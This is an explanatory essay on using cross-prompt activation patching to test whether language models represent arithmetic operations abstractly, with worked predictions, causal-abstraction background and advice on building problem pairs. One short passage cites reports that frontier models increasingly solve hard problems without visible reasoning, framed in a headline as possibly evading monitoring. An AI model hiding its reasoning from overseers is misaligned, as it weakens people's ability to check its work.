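# Cross-prompt activation patching as a test of symbolic abstraction in arithmetic word problems

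## The question, and the parts of a transformer needed to test it

Arithmetic word problems are a common test of mathematical reasoning in large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. For example: "Ann has 8 stickers and gives away 2. How many stickers does she have left?" This problem is concrete because it uses numbers. Its symbolic version uses letters instead: "Ann has x stickers and gives away y. How many stickers does she have left?" The answers are 6 and x - y. Both problems call for the same operation, subtracting the second quantity from the first, and differ only in their operands, the numbers or letters to which the operation applies.

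A model that answers 6 may have worked out from the story that the second quantity is subtracted from the first, in a form that would apply to any two numbers, and then done the subtraction. Or it may have used a surface shortcut, which gets the right answer from wording or familiar patterns without working out how the quantities are related. "Gives away" goes with subtraction in many school exercises, and a model trained on enough of them might produce 6 from little more than the phrase and the two numerals. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a model could choose subtraction out of habit when the problem contains "gives away" and still subtract correctly for any pair of numbers. The operation would then be general even though the model chose it from a surface cue.

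Cross-prompt patching is a way to look for the operation inside the model. An experimenter copies an internal state from a run on a symbolic problem into a run on a concrete problem, then checks whether the answer becomes the result of applying the symbolic problem's operation to the concrete problem's numbers. In the central study, *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the method mainly to Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, and to two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

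### Why final answers do not settle it

Most benchmarks score only the final answer, so they don't separate the skill of forming the right expression from the skill of computing its value. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the pay is 12 × (50/60) = $10. A model that answers 12 may have missed the conversion from minutes to hours, or it may have formed the right expression and miscalculated, but the score is the same either way. The distinction matters because the models in their study were much better at writing the expression than at computing its value.

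The best-known evidence for shortcuts comes from *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, turned each into a template, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The reasoning steps stayed the same, but accuracy varied. Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets of 100 problems, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Changing the numbers reduced accuracy more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was above the centre of the model's distribution across the new sets, as one would expect if some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from training and not reasoning formally.

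The scores do not fully support that conclusion. Cheng and colleagues point out that a drop on new numbers can also come from worse arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They kept the new values close to the original ranges and report that the models' arithmetic remained accurate there. But this argument is about averages and does not identify what went wrong on any given problem. The results are also limited to models available in 2024, and even among these the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and for Llama3-8b, which is the same size and generation as the main model in the patching study.

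One way to remove arithmetic from the test is to have the model write a short program and let a computer run it. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, did this with 1,121 GSM8K problems and 6,701 variants that changed the numbers but not the required program. Llama-3.1-8B solved 88.9% of the originals and 75.7% of the variants. Some of that gap is unrelated to reasoning. About 8% of the GSM8K variants have a wrong reference answer, though Zhou and colleagues say that filtering these out changes the gaps only modestly. In a related set of runs, automatic rounding alone raised accuracy on the variants by roughly 6 to 8 points.

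Their more telling result came when they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B further on correct programs for GSM8K problems and counted the errors again. The number of problems that Llama got right in the original but wrong in at least one variant fell from 431 to about 212, so the model had become steadier. But the number that it got wrong in the original and in every variant rose from 20 to 48, and for Mistral that number rose from 158 to just over 200. The mislabelled variants are an unlikely cause of the rise, because they were there before and after the training. Zhou and colleagues describe the outcome as "consistency without correctness". The phrase is a little strong, given that Llama's overall accuracy on GSM8K also went up, but consistent answers can still be wrong. A program that leaves out one step of the story will leave it out for every set of numbers. Steady answers across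 equivalent problems are therefore evidence of a stable procedure, but that procedure may be a memorised template, and it may be wrong.

So errors and consistency aren't enough to distinguish an operation from a template. That requires some access to what happens between the prompt and the answer.

### From prompt to prediction

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. It then turns the token at each position into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer takes it as input and adds to it. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), shares Llama's design and has 32 layers and a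 residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions: it looks at the residual stream at the current position and at earlier ones, and writes a mixture of what it finds into the current one. The MLP block (a small feed-forward network) works within one position and has no view of the others. Because both components add their output to the stream and do not replace it, the state at a position after layer L is a plain sum:

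state after layer L = initial token vector + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers and at different positions. This matters for patching because an experimenter who overwrites the stream at one position and layer replaces everything the model has accumulated at that position up to that layer.

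In these models, a position cannot attend to later positions. In Ann's problem, the state at "8" cannot contain anything about giving away, because those words come later. The state at "away" can reflect the verb but not the 2. Only the last position, the final token of the prompt, has access to the whole text, and it is also where the model predicts the first token of its answer. If the model forms an operation and uses it to answer, the effects of that operation must reach the last position at some layer. The numbers must also affect that position, and since they enter the model at earlier positions, attention must carry them, or something computed from them, to the last one.

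After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix and obtains one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Researchers often work with the logarithm of the result, the log-probability:

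log-probability of a token = its logit - log(sum of the exponentials of all logits)

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative values. Suppose a toy vocabulary contains only the tokens "8", "2" and "x", with logits of 3, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and their log-probabilities are about -0.17, -2.17 and -3.17. Raising the logit of "2" would lower the log-probability of "8" even if the logit of "8" stayed the same, because the probabilities must sum to one. An answer's log-probability can therefore fall only because the logits of other tokens rose.

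All of this takes place in one pass through the layers. A model may instead reason in text before answering, called a chain of thought, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. The patching test deliberately excludes this, to measure what the model can do before it has written anything. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

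### Patching one run into another

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states. The experimenter then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the state at one place with the saved one and lets the rest of the run proceed as usual. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the state at that place carried information about the landmark or its location. If nothing changes, either that place does not matter for the answer or the model can reach the answer another way. Repeating this for every layer shows where the relevant information is.

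The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both sentences are in English, concern a landmark and ask for a location, so the patch doesn't change those features and any effect must come from what differs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the source were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would locate the language of the prompt and not the landmark.

For arithmetic, the run that supplies the state (the source run) could use the symbolic problem about Ann, who has x stickers and gives away y. The run that receives it (the recipient run) could use a concrete addition problem: "Ben has 5 stickers and buys 3 more. How many stickers does he have?" Without a patch, the model answers 8. The experimenter replaces the residual stream at the last position, at one layer, with the state from Ann's problem. The patch does not change the earlier positions, so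 the 5 and the 3 are still available to attention in later layers. If the patched state carries "first number minus second" in a form that the remaining layers can use, the model should lean towards 5 - 3 = 2. This recombined answer is the result of applying the source problem's operation to the recipient problem's numbers. Cheng and colleagues call it the "target answer", and call the source run "clean" and the recipient run "corrupted". Much of the patching literature uses the same two labels, but they fit poorly here because Ben's problem has not been corrupted.

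In the Louvre example, "Paris" is the answer to the source prompt, so a patch that makes the model output "Paris" may only have transferred a finished answer. In the arithmetic version, 2 is not the answer to either prompt. Ann's problem contains no numbers, and Ben's problem by itself leads to 8. To get 2 by subtraction, the model has to combine information from both runs.

### Why intervene at all

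An easier method would be to train a probe, a classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from the model's internal states. One could collect last-position states from a few thousand word problems, label each state with the operation its problem calls for, and test whether the probe can predict the label for problems it wasn't trained on. If it can, the states differ systematically between addition and subtraction problems.

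That is a correlation, and it leaves two gaps. First, the probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the operation. If most of the subtraction problems contain "gives away" and most of the addition problems contain "buys", a classifier that detects the verb will score well even if the model's states don't represent the operation. More varied wording narrows this gap. Second, the model may never use the information that the probe has found, and varying the wording doesn't address this. A state of several thousand numbers holds a lot of information about the prompt, and not all of it affects the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal workings of neural networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe how work with probes between 2016 and 2019 built up a rich catalogue of information present in models' states, and they warn that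 researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from its presence alone.

Patching addresses the second gap. The recipient runs with and without the patch use the same model, prompt and numbers, and differ only in the state the experimenter replaced. If the answer changes, the replacement caused the change, so the later layers must respond to something in that state.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a positive result picks out whatever differs between the two prompts, and holds only for prompts of the kind tested. Ann's and Ben's problems differ in the operation, but also in the verb, the name and the use of letters, and the patched state may carry traces of all four. Any of these differences could lower the log-probability of 8. A rise in the log-probability of 2 is harder to explain without the operation, provided the same happens with many other pairs of numbers.

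## What each explanation predicts when a state is patched

To test whether a model works out an operation and then applies it to the numbers, it helps to write that hypothesis as a small causal model: a few variables, with a rule for how each depends on the others. For a problem with two numbers, it looks like this:

O = the operation that the story calls for

a, b = the first and second numbers in the story

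answer = O(a, b)

In Ann's problem, O is "first number minus second", whether the story uses numbers or letters. Under the hypothesis, the equations imply that changing only the numbers does not change O, and that the story affects the answer only by determining O, so the name and the verb no longer matter once O is set. Some word problems don't fit this hypothesis. If the question is how many more stickers the richer child has, the order of the subtraction depends on which number is larger, so changing the numbers can change O.

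### Comparing the small model with the network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains how to compare a model of this kind with a neural network. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the small model computes 3 and then 6. For 4, 5 and 6, it computes 9 and then 15. If we run it on 1, 2 and 3 again but set the intermediate sum to 9, its value for the other input, the output is 12, because the third number is still 3. This is an interchange intervention. It sets one variable to the value it had for a different input and runs the rest of the calculation on the original input.

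An experimenter can do the same to the network by patching the place where it supposedly stores the intermediate sum. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12. In the word-problem model, the intervention sets O to its value in the source problem and leaves the recipient's a and b alone:

answer after the interchange = O_source(a_recipient, b_recipient)

The small causal model gives the recombined answer before any state is patched. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes this point about interchange interventions in general, where only the causal model's output, not the network's, is known in advance.

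If the small model and the network agree for every pairing of source and recipient, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. It is a simpler description that stays accurate both when the network runs normally and when someone intervenes. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, express this requirement as an equality. Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the small model's terms must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the small model.

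The comparison can fail to find the hypothesised structure. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two networks trained on a hard set of logical inference problems. They found part of the structure in a network that solved 88% of the problems and was based on BERT, an early transformer. They found none in an older kind of network that solved 46%.

Because agreement can be partial, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, also describe interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the small model give the same output. Their worked example is a hand-built network that looks at two pairs of shapes and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. It has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 pairings of source and recipient for a single swap, so a computer can check them all. A score for word problems has to come from a sample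 because there are too many pairings to check. Cheng and colleagues used 1,200 templates with numbers up to 50. Even with only two numbers per template, that would allow about three million problems and trillions of pairings.

The score depends on which pairings are in that sample. If the source and the recipient both call for addition, the interchange changes nothing in the small model, so a network that is unaffected by the patch will agree with that model. If half the pairings were like this, such a network could score 50% without using the patched state. Pairings are informative only when the source and the recipient call for different operations that give different answers.

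The prediction also depends on which layer is patched. The patch overwrites the whole residual stream at the last position, so it sets O and leaves a and b alone only at a layer where the operation has reached that position and the numbers have not. From earlier measurements on Llama-3 8B, Cheng and colleagues expected this window at layers 13 and 14, with the operands arriving at layers 15 and 16 and the calculation taking place at layer 18. The hypothesis therefore predicts that only a patch at an intermediate layer can produce the recombined answer. A patch made too early should do little, because the source's operation has not yet arrived. A patch after the last layer must reproduce the source's own prediction exactly, because the model computes its output from that state alone.

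### One example, five explanations

In this example, the recipient prompt is "Ben has 8 stickers and gets 2 more". Without a patch, the model answers 10. The source prompt is "Ann has x stickers and gives away y", whose answer is x - y. The table shows what to expect from a patch in the middle layers.

| Explanation | Effect of the patch | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The patched state carries the operation, and later layers apply it to 8 and 2 | 6 becomes more likely and 10 less likely | 6 |
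| The patched state has no influence on the answer | No change | 10 |
| The patched state carries the source's own next token | "x" becomes more likely, and 6 and 10 less likely | "x" |
| The patch damages the run in a general way | 10 becomes less likely, and probability scatters over many tokens | None in particular |
| The model chose subtraction because of the words "gives away", and the patched state carries that choice | 6 becomes more likely and 10 less likely | 6 |

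The equations show why a carried operation and a cue-word shortcut lead to the same answer. The patch acts on O and tests what happens after it, while the shortcut explains how the text determined O earlier, in the source run. No number of patches with these two prompts will therefore separate the two explanations, and an experimenter needs prompts in which the cue word and the operation point to different answers.

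General damage is easier to distinguish from a carried operation, but doing so requires checking other numbers besides 6. Suppose that 10 has a probability of 0.9 before the patch and 6 has 0.01. A damaging patch might lower 10 to 0.2 and spread the lost probability over other tokens, leaving 6 with 0.05. The log-probability of 6 would then rise from about -4.6 to -3.0, even though nothing resembling subtraction had reached the recipient run. If 5 and 7 rose just as much, the rise in 6 would be little evidence that the patch carried subtraction. The operands 8 and 2 are useful because the four basic operations give different results for them (10, 6, 16 and 4), so a patch that carried multiplication would not look like one that carried subtraction.

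A result of 10 is also ambiguous, because the model may have another route to its answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in testing whether a model uses the sum of the first two numbers in three-number problems. With the final answer held fixed, patching that sum produced the predicted answer in only 0.3% of cases, but an answer the model had already formed could have overridden the patch. In a second test, which removed the formed answer first, the effects were again close to zero. This result is also hard to interpret, because removing the answer alone changed the output digit in about 68% of pairs, and the test had no positive control (a case in which a patch was known to work).

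### Why the source problem uses letters

The source could also be a concrete problem. In one of their tests, Cheng and colleagues patched from a problem that calls for 5 + 3 into one that calls for 11 - 7. They followed three answers:

- 18 is 11 + 7, the source's operation applied to the recipient's numbers.
- 8 is the source's own answer. The patch may have carried it ready-made, or carried the operation and both operands so that later layers could compute it.
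- 4 is the recipient's own answer, which should remain if the patch has no effect.

A fourth outcome, which they did not track, would be 2 (5 - 3). This would mean the patch carried the numbers but not the operation.

Using different numbers in the two problems improves on a simpler design, which Cheng and colleagues used to find the important layers. In that design, both problems contained 5 and 3, but one called for addition and the other for subtraction. The source's own answer and the recombined answer were therefore both 8, which leaves the same ambiguity as "Paris" in the Louvre example. With 5 + 3 and 11 - 7, the source's own answer is 8 and the recombined answer is 18.

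Even so, a state from a concrete problem may contain its operands, its answer or a partial calculation. To argue that an 18 came from the operation alone, the experimenter needs evidence that the operands had not yet reached the last position at that layer. A symbolic source makes this evidence unnecessary. As long as the instructions around it contain no numerals, the source run has no numbers to pass on at any layer, so a 6 must come from the 8 and the 2 in Ben's prompt.

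Even with a symbolic source, the patched state can carry traces of the verb, the name and the letters. Cheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the symbolic source ensures that "only abstraction" is transferred.

The letters also tend to lower the probability of every numerical answer, including the correct recombined one, because the patched state comes from a run that is about to output "x". Cheng and colleagues allowed for this somewhat loosely. They expected the log-probability of the recombined answer to rise from about layer 13, but they also expected the log-probabilities of both numerical answers to fall because the source states predict "x". These expectations are compatible if the rise comes in the middle layers and the fall in later ones. Unless the layers are specified, the recombined answer's log-probability would match one of their predictions whether it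 rose or fell. A sharper prediction is that the log-probability of 6 overtakes that of 10 within a stated range of layers.

### Why to fix the prediction beforehand

Four of the five explanations in the table predict that the patch will change the output, so a change alone rules out only the fifth, that the patched state has no influence. The specific answer provides most of the evidence, because an answer of 6 also counts against a copied "x" and against general damage.

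Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) state in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching can distinguish two hypotheses only if they predict different outputs for at least one of the internal states the patches produce. An experimenter can check this before reading any output. If the predictions agree for all of those states, running more of the same patches will not help. Adding a new kind of patch can help, and it never makes hypotheses harder to separate.

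In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models keep track of who goes with what. Their recipient prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks about Tim. The source prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks about Ann. They copied the state at the last position of the source into the same position in the recipient. If the patched state means "look in the second clause", the answer should be jam. If it means "look up Ann", the answer should be ale. If it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should be pie, and if the patch has no effect, the answer should stay tea.

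Earlier work, often with only two or three clauses, had mostly supported lookup by position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used 20 clauses and found that position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour when the patch pointed to the middle of the list. They acknowledge that, because pie is the source's own answer, a patch that carried a finished answer would look the same as one that carried a pointer, and they needed a further experiment to separate the two. A symbolic arithmetic source avoids this particular overlap.

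Naming the predicted answer only after patching would make the test much weaker. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and some number might briefly become more likely at any of them, so someone who looks through them all can usually find a result to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. It collects cases in which methods for explaining neural networks, including causal ones, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives, and notes that psychology responded to a similar problem with pre-registration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

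*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that a falsifiable claim needs predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) adds that setting a numerical threshold in advance prevents an author from quietly replacing a claim that misses it with a weaker one.

Such rules also limit negative conclusions. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* reports a follow-up test for a running total at the end of the sentence that introduces the second number. The largest estimated effect was close to zero, at 0.018. But a negative conclusion required an upper bound below 0.02, and none of the bounds was that low, so the result was recorded as "unclear".

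For Ben's problem, a complete prediction would be that the answer 6 overtakes 10 and gains more than other numbers do, at layers chosen using separate data.

### What a recombined answer would support

"The model represents the operation abstractly" can mean at least three things, and they need different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model represents the operation separately from the numbers, so that one can change without the other. An answer of 18 in the test with two concrete problems would support this. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) addresses the same question by varying one ingredient at a time in a model that writes out its reasoning. When the paired problems had different operations but the same numbers, the effect of patching was concentrated in a band of layers ending at layer 36. When only the numbers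 differed, the effect appeared only at layer 40. This suggests that the model determines the operation and the numbers at different layers. It is less direct evidence than an answer of 18 would be, because it does not show the model applying one problem's operation to another's numbers.

A stronger claim is that the model represents the operation similarly in symbolic and concrete problems. Only a patch between the two forms can test this. A result of 6 would support the claim, because it would mean that the later layers use a state formed from a story about x and y much as they use one formed from a story with numbers. The two states need only be similar in the respects that the later layers depend on.

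Patching between two formats of the same calculation is not a strong test by itself, because both have the same correct answer, and a patch that corrects the model's output might only have carried that answer across. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports patches between arithmetic written in symbols, in words and in code, for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. As controls, it also reports patches from calculations with different numbers and patches of randomly chosen neurons.

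The strongest claim is that the model runs a general symbolic procedure that derives the operation from the relations in the story, whatever the wording, and can apply it to any numbers. An answer of 6 is consistent with this claim but is far from proving it. The patch copies O from the source run, so it does not test how the model got from the story to O, or how the later layers get from O, 8 and 2 to 6.

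Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar distinction about experiments that make a model refuse a request by changing its internal state. Such an experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that the experimenter has found the model's refusal mechanism, because other mechanisms may fit the same evidence. In arithmetic, one such alternative is a network with a separate internal signal for each of the four operations and a memorised table of results for small numbers, which would also answer 6.

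## Writing the pairs of problems

For their patching experiments, Cheng and colleagues had a language model write 1,200 templates, which they filled in to make 3,600 short word problems. The templates come in sets whose members have almost the same story but require different operations. There are 150 pairs for addition and subtraction, 150 pairs for multiplication and division, and 150 sets of four for problems with two operations, such as x + y - z. In one pair, someone has some apples and either gets more or gives some away. In another, the solver is given the power each server rack uses and must find the total, or is given the total and must find the average per rack. The names come from a list of 30, and the numbers are whole numbers up to 50.

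Templates written by a model need checking. One example pair in the paper has its labels swapped. A problem about saving photos and the space that remains is labelled plus, and a problem about cloud storage adding space is labelled minus. If the data contain the same mistake, an experimenter using 8 and 2 would expect 10 from a source that calls for subtraction, and would score a successful patch as a failure.

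### Numbers that keep the answers apart

The experimenter infers the operation from the answer, so the recipient's numbers must give a different answer for each operation, and many small numbers do not.

| Numbers | Sum | Difference | Product | Quotient | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | Subtraction and division agree |
| 6 and 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 2 | The difference equals an operand |
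| 9 and 3 | 12 | 6 | 27 | 3 | The quotient equals an operand |
| 8 and 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 4 | None |

If a problem uses the numbers 4 and 2, an answer of 2 could come from subtraction, division or repeating a number in the prompt. With 6 and 3, an answer of 3 could come from either subtraction or repetition.

Suppose the first number is k times the second, so that division gives a whole number. The sum, difference, product and quotient differ from one another and from both operands if the second number is at least 2, and k is at least 3 and not equal to the second number. Only 79 pairs of numbers up to 50 meet these conditions. Over a thousand pairs are available if the experiment is limited to addition and subtraction, because the first number only has to be larger than the second and not twice as large.

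The recipient's numbers have to work with the source's operation as well as the recipient's own. Patching division into "Ben has 5 stickers and buys 3 more" would make the expected answer 5/3, which is awkward to measure as a single token.

Cheng and colleagues set the limit of 50 to avoid numbers that the model splits into several tokens, but whether the limit achieves this depends on the model. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) lists the numbers that several model families store as single tokens. The range is 0 to 999 for Llama-3, but only 0 to 9 for Qwen3 and Gemma-2. In a model that reads one digit at a time, the first token of the answer cannot distinguish addition from multiplication even with 8 and 2, because 10 and 16 both begin with the token "1". This could affect the Qwen 2.5 results if that model's tokeniser works like Qwen3's. In *Are Linguistic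 and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) avoid the problem by requiring the first answer tokens of two paired prompts to differ and filtering the prompts separately for each model family.

### Setting the wording against the operation

Ann's problem cannot expose a cue-word shortcut, because "gives away" suggests subtraction, which is also the correct operation. Most of the addition and subtraction examples that Cheng and colleagues print have the same limitation.

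Research on how people solve word problems offers a remedy. *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems difficult, describes a shortcut called direct translation, in which students take "more" to mean addition and "less" to mean subtraction. To detect it, researchers use problems whose cue word suggests the wrong operation. In *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance*, Daroczy, Meurers and colleagues (2020) give the example of a man who spent 74 euros and now has 23. "Spent" suggests subtraction, but he started with 74 + 23 = 97 euros. Similarly, if Ann gave away 2 stickers and has 6 left, she started with 2 + 6 = 8.

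Daroczy and colleagues vary the cue word and the operation independently, which gives four kinds of problem. The same design works for symbolic sources. In the table below, the recipient problem is "Ben has 8 bags with 2 stickers in each. How many stickers does he have?" Without a patch, the model answers 16.

| Symbolic source | Operation | Cue suggests | Answer if the patch carries the operation | Answer if it carries the cue |
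|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has x stickers and gets y more. How many now? | x + y | Addition | 10 | 10 |
| Ann has x stickers and gives away y. How many now? | x - y | Subtraction | 6 | 6 |
| Ann gave away x stickers and has y left. How many at first? | x + y | Subtraction | 10 | 6 |
| Ann has x stickers after getting y more. How many before? | x - y | Addition | 6 | 10 |

Only the last two rows separate the explanations. The recipient calls for multiplication so that neither prediction matches the unpatched answer.

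These rows do not rule out every surface shortcut. A model might have learned that "gave away" together with "at first" means addition, which is still a rule about wording. More varied problems make such rules less plausible. *The Mathematics Anxiety-Complexity Effect in Word Problems* includes one that does not ask about an earlier amount. A thief has stolen 54 diamonds, the police recover 28, and the question is how many they still have to find. Recovering diamonds suggests a gain, but the answer requires subtraction.

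Misleading cue words have affected language models too. Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, wrote 500 pairs of problems that differed in one sentence. One version might say that Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice, and the other that Alice has 3 more than Bob. Both describe the same situation, but finding how many apples Bob has requires subtraction, which only "fewer" suggests. All the models were less accurate when the cue was misleading, and the difference was statistically significant in 20 of 23 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo, when reasoning in writing, was 90.4% accurate with the helpful cue and 72.4% accurate with the misleading one. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the effect may be a different size in current models.

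When Opedal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct the grammar of their problems, it sometimes replaced a misleading comparison with an equivalent one whose cue word matched the operation, and they had to filter these problems out. Anyone who uses a model to write or polish cue-word problems should expect the same. Checking the answers will not catch the change, because the rewritten problem has the same correct answer.

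### Which number is subtracted

An answer of 6 from the numbers 8 and 2 also does not show which subtraction rule the patch transferred. It could be "first number minus second" or "larger number minus smaller", and nearly all simple subtraction stories fit both.

An experimenter can separate them by reversing the order of the quantities. In "Ann gives away x of her y stickers", the answer is y - x, the second quantity minus the first. The experimenter can also reverse the numbers in the recipient prompt, as in "Ben has 2 stickers and gets 8 more".

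| Source's operation | Recipient's numbers | If the patch carries the order | If it carries "larger minus smaller" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minus second | 8, then 2 | 6 | 6 |
| First minus second | 2, then 8 | -6 | 6 |
| Second minus first | 8, then 2 | -6 | 6 |
| Second minus first | 2, then 8 | 6 | 6 |

The two middle rows are informative, but they rely on negative answers, which language models handle less well. Jobanputra and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) usually subtracted correctly when the result was positive and failed when it was negative, often giving the right number without the minus sign. Llama-3 8B got 8.1% of the negative results right, or 33.5% ignoring the sign. The instruction-tuned version reached 91.4%. But the tuned models could write up to 500 tokens and the others only 20, so some of the improvement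 may come from written reasoning, which the patching test excludes. If a model tends to drop minus signs, a 6 in the middle rows would not show that it had ignored the order.

A rise in the score of "-" is also ambiguous, because a patched state might promote it as the symbol for subtraction rather than as the start of -6. Cheng and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama-3 8B raise the scores of tokens that name the operation, such as "+" and "add". The outer rows provide a check, because the score of "-" should rise there only if it stands for subtraction.

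Problems with two operations avoid negative numbers altogether. With 6, 2 and 1, the four combinations in the dataset give these answers:

6 + 2 + 1 = 9

6 + 2 - 1 = 7

6 - 2 + 1 = 5

6 - 2 - 1 = 3

A rule such as "subtract the smallest number" gives 7 for both middle lines, whereas a rule that depends on order gives 7 and 5. All four answers are single digits, so they also suit a model that reads one digit at a time. But the model must be able to solve such problems. Llama-3 8B got only 16.5% of the two-operation problems right, so Cheng and colleagues report patching results on them only for the Qwen models.

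The letters should vary too. If x always comes first in the source, it is hard to tell whether a patch carries "x minus y" or "first minus second". A source in which Ann has y stickers and gives away x swaps the letters but keeps the order of the operation, so the predicted answer for 8 and 2 is still 6.

### How similar the two stories should be

Cheng and colleagues patched activations between minimally different templates and between randomly chosen ones. Minimally different templates share the same objects, sentence structure and most of their words, so fewer differences could explain an effect. But the words that differ usually include the verb, which changes along with the operation, so careful matching can make the cue-word problem worse.

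Unrelated templates can show that an operation does not depend on a shared topic, for example if a state from a story about seashells makes the model subtract in a story about server racks. However, the patch also brings in more unrelated information, which may disrupt the recipient run. A negative result is then harder to interpret, because the patch might still have transferred the operation between similar stories. Similar templates are therefore a sensible starting point, and unrelated ones can then test how far a positive result extends.

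The two prompts may also differ in length. The basic patch is well defined anyway, because every prompt has a last position, but length can still be an unwanted difference. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* reports padding the shorter problem of each pair so that length could not account for the effect of an extra step.

An experimenter who patches earlier positions also has to line up the tokens, and equal length is not enough. "Gets 2 more" and "gives away 2" both have three words, but the number is second in one and third in the other, so copying states position by position would put the state for "away" where the 2 should be. "Finds 2" and "loses 2" line up. Replacing numbers with letters can also change the number of tokens, depending on how the tokeniser treats the spaces before them, so the experimenter should check the tokens rather than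 the words. Kisako and colleagues match the tokenised length of each pair for this reason.

The prompts should also end the same way. If the source ends with an instruction to give an expression and the recipient with an instruction to give a whole number, the patch may transfer the source's instruction along with the operation.

### Keeping only problems the model can solve

If a model reads Ann's symbolic problem and writes x + y, its state may not contain subtraction for the patch to transfer, and a failed patch would be little evidence about how the model represents subtraction. Before patching, the experimenter should therefore keep only pairs in which the model gives the right expression for the symbolic problem and the right number for the concrete one. It also helps to check that the model can calculate the recombined answer. If it cannot solve an ordinary subtraction problem with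 8 and 2, it may fail to answer 6 after the patch because it cannot do the arithmetic.

The first token is not enough to score an answer to the symbolic problem. Both x + y and x - y begin with "x", so the model has to write the whole expression. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether an expression matched the reference, and its judgments agreed with their own on 94% of 120 examples. It wrongly accepted some expressions, such as y × 12 as equivalent to (12/x) × y. For problems with a single operation, substituting a few pairs of numbers into both expressions and comparing the results is simpler and safer.

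This screening matters because more than half of the symbolic GSM8K problems would be unusable as sources for Llama-3 8B. In tests that separated writing the right expression from calculating its value, and without written reasoning, Llama-3 8B gave the right symbolic expression for 45.7% of the problems and Qwen 2.5 32B for 76.8%.

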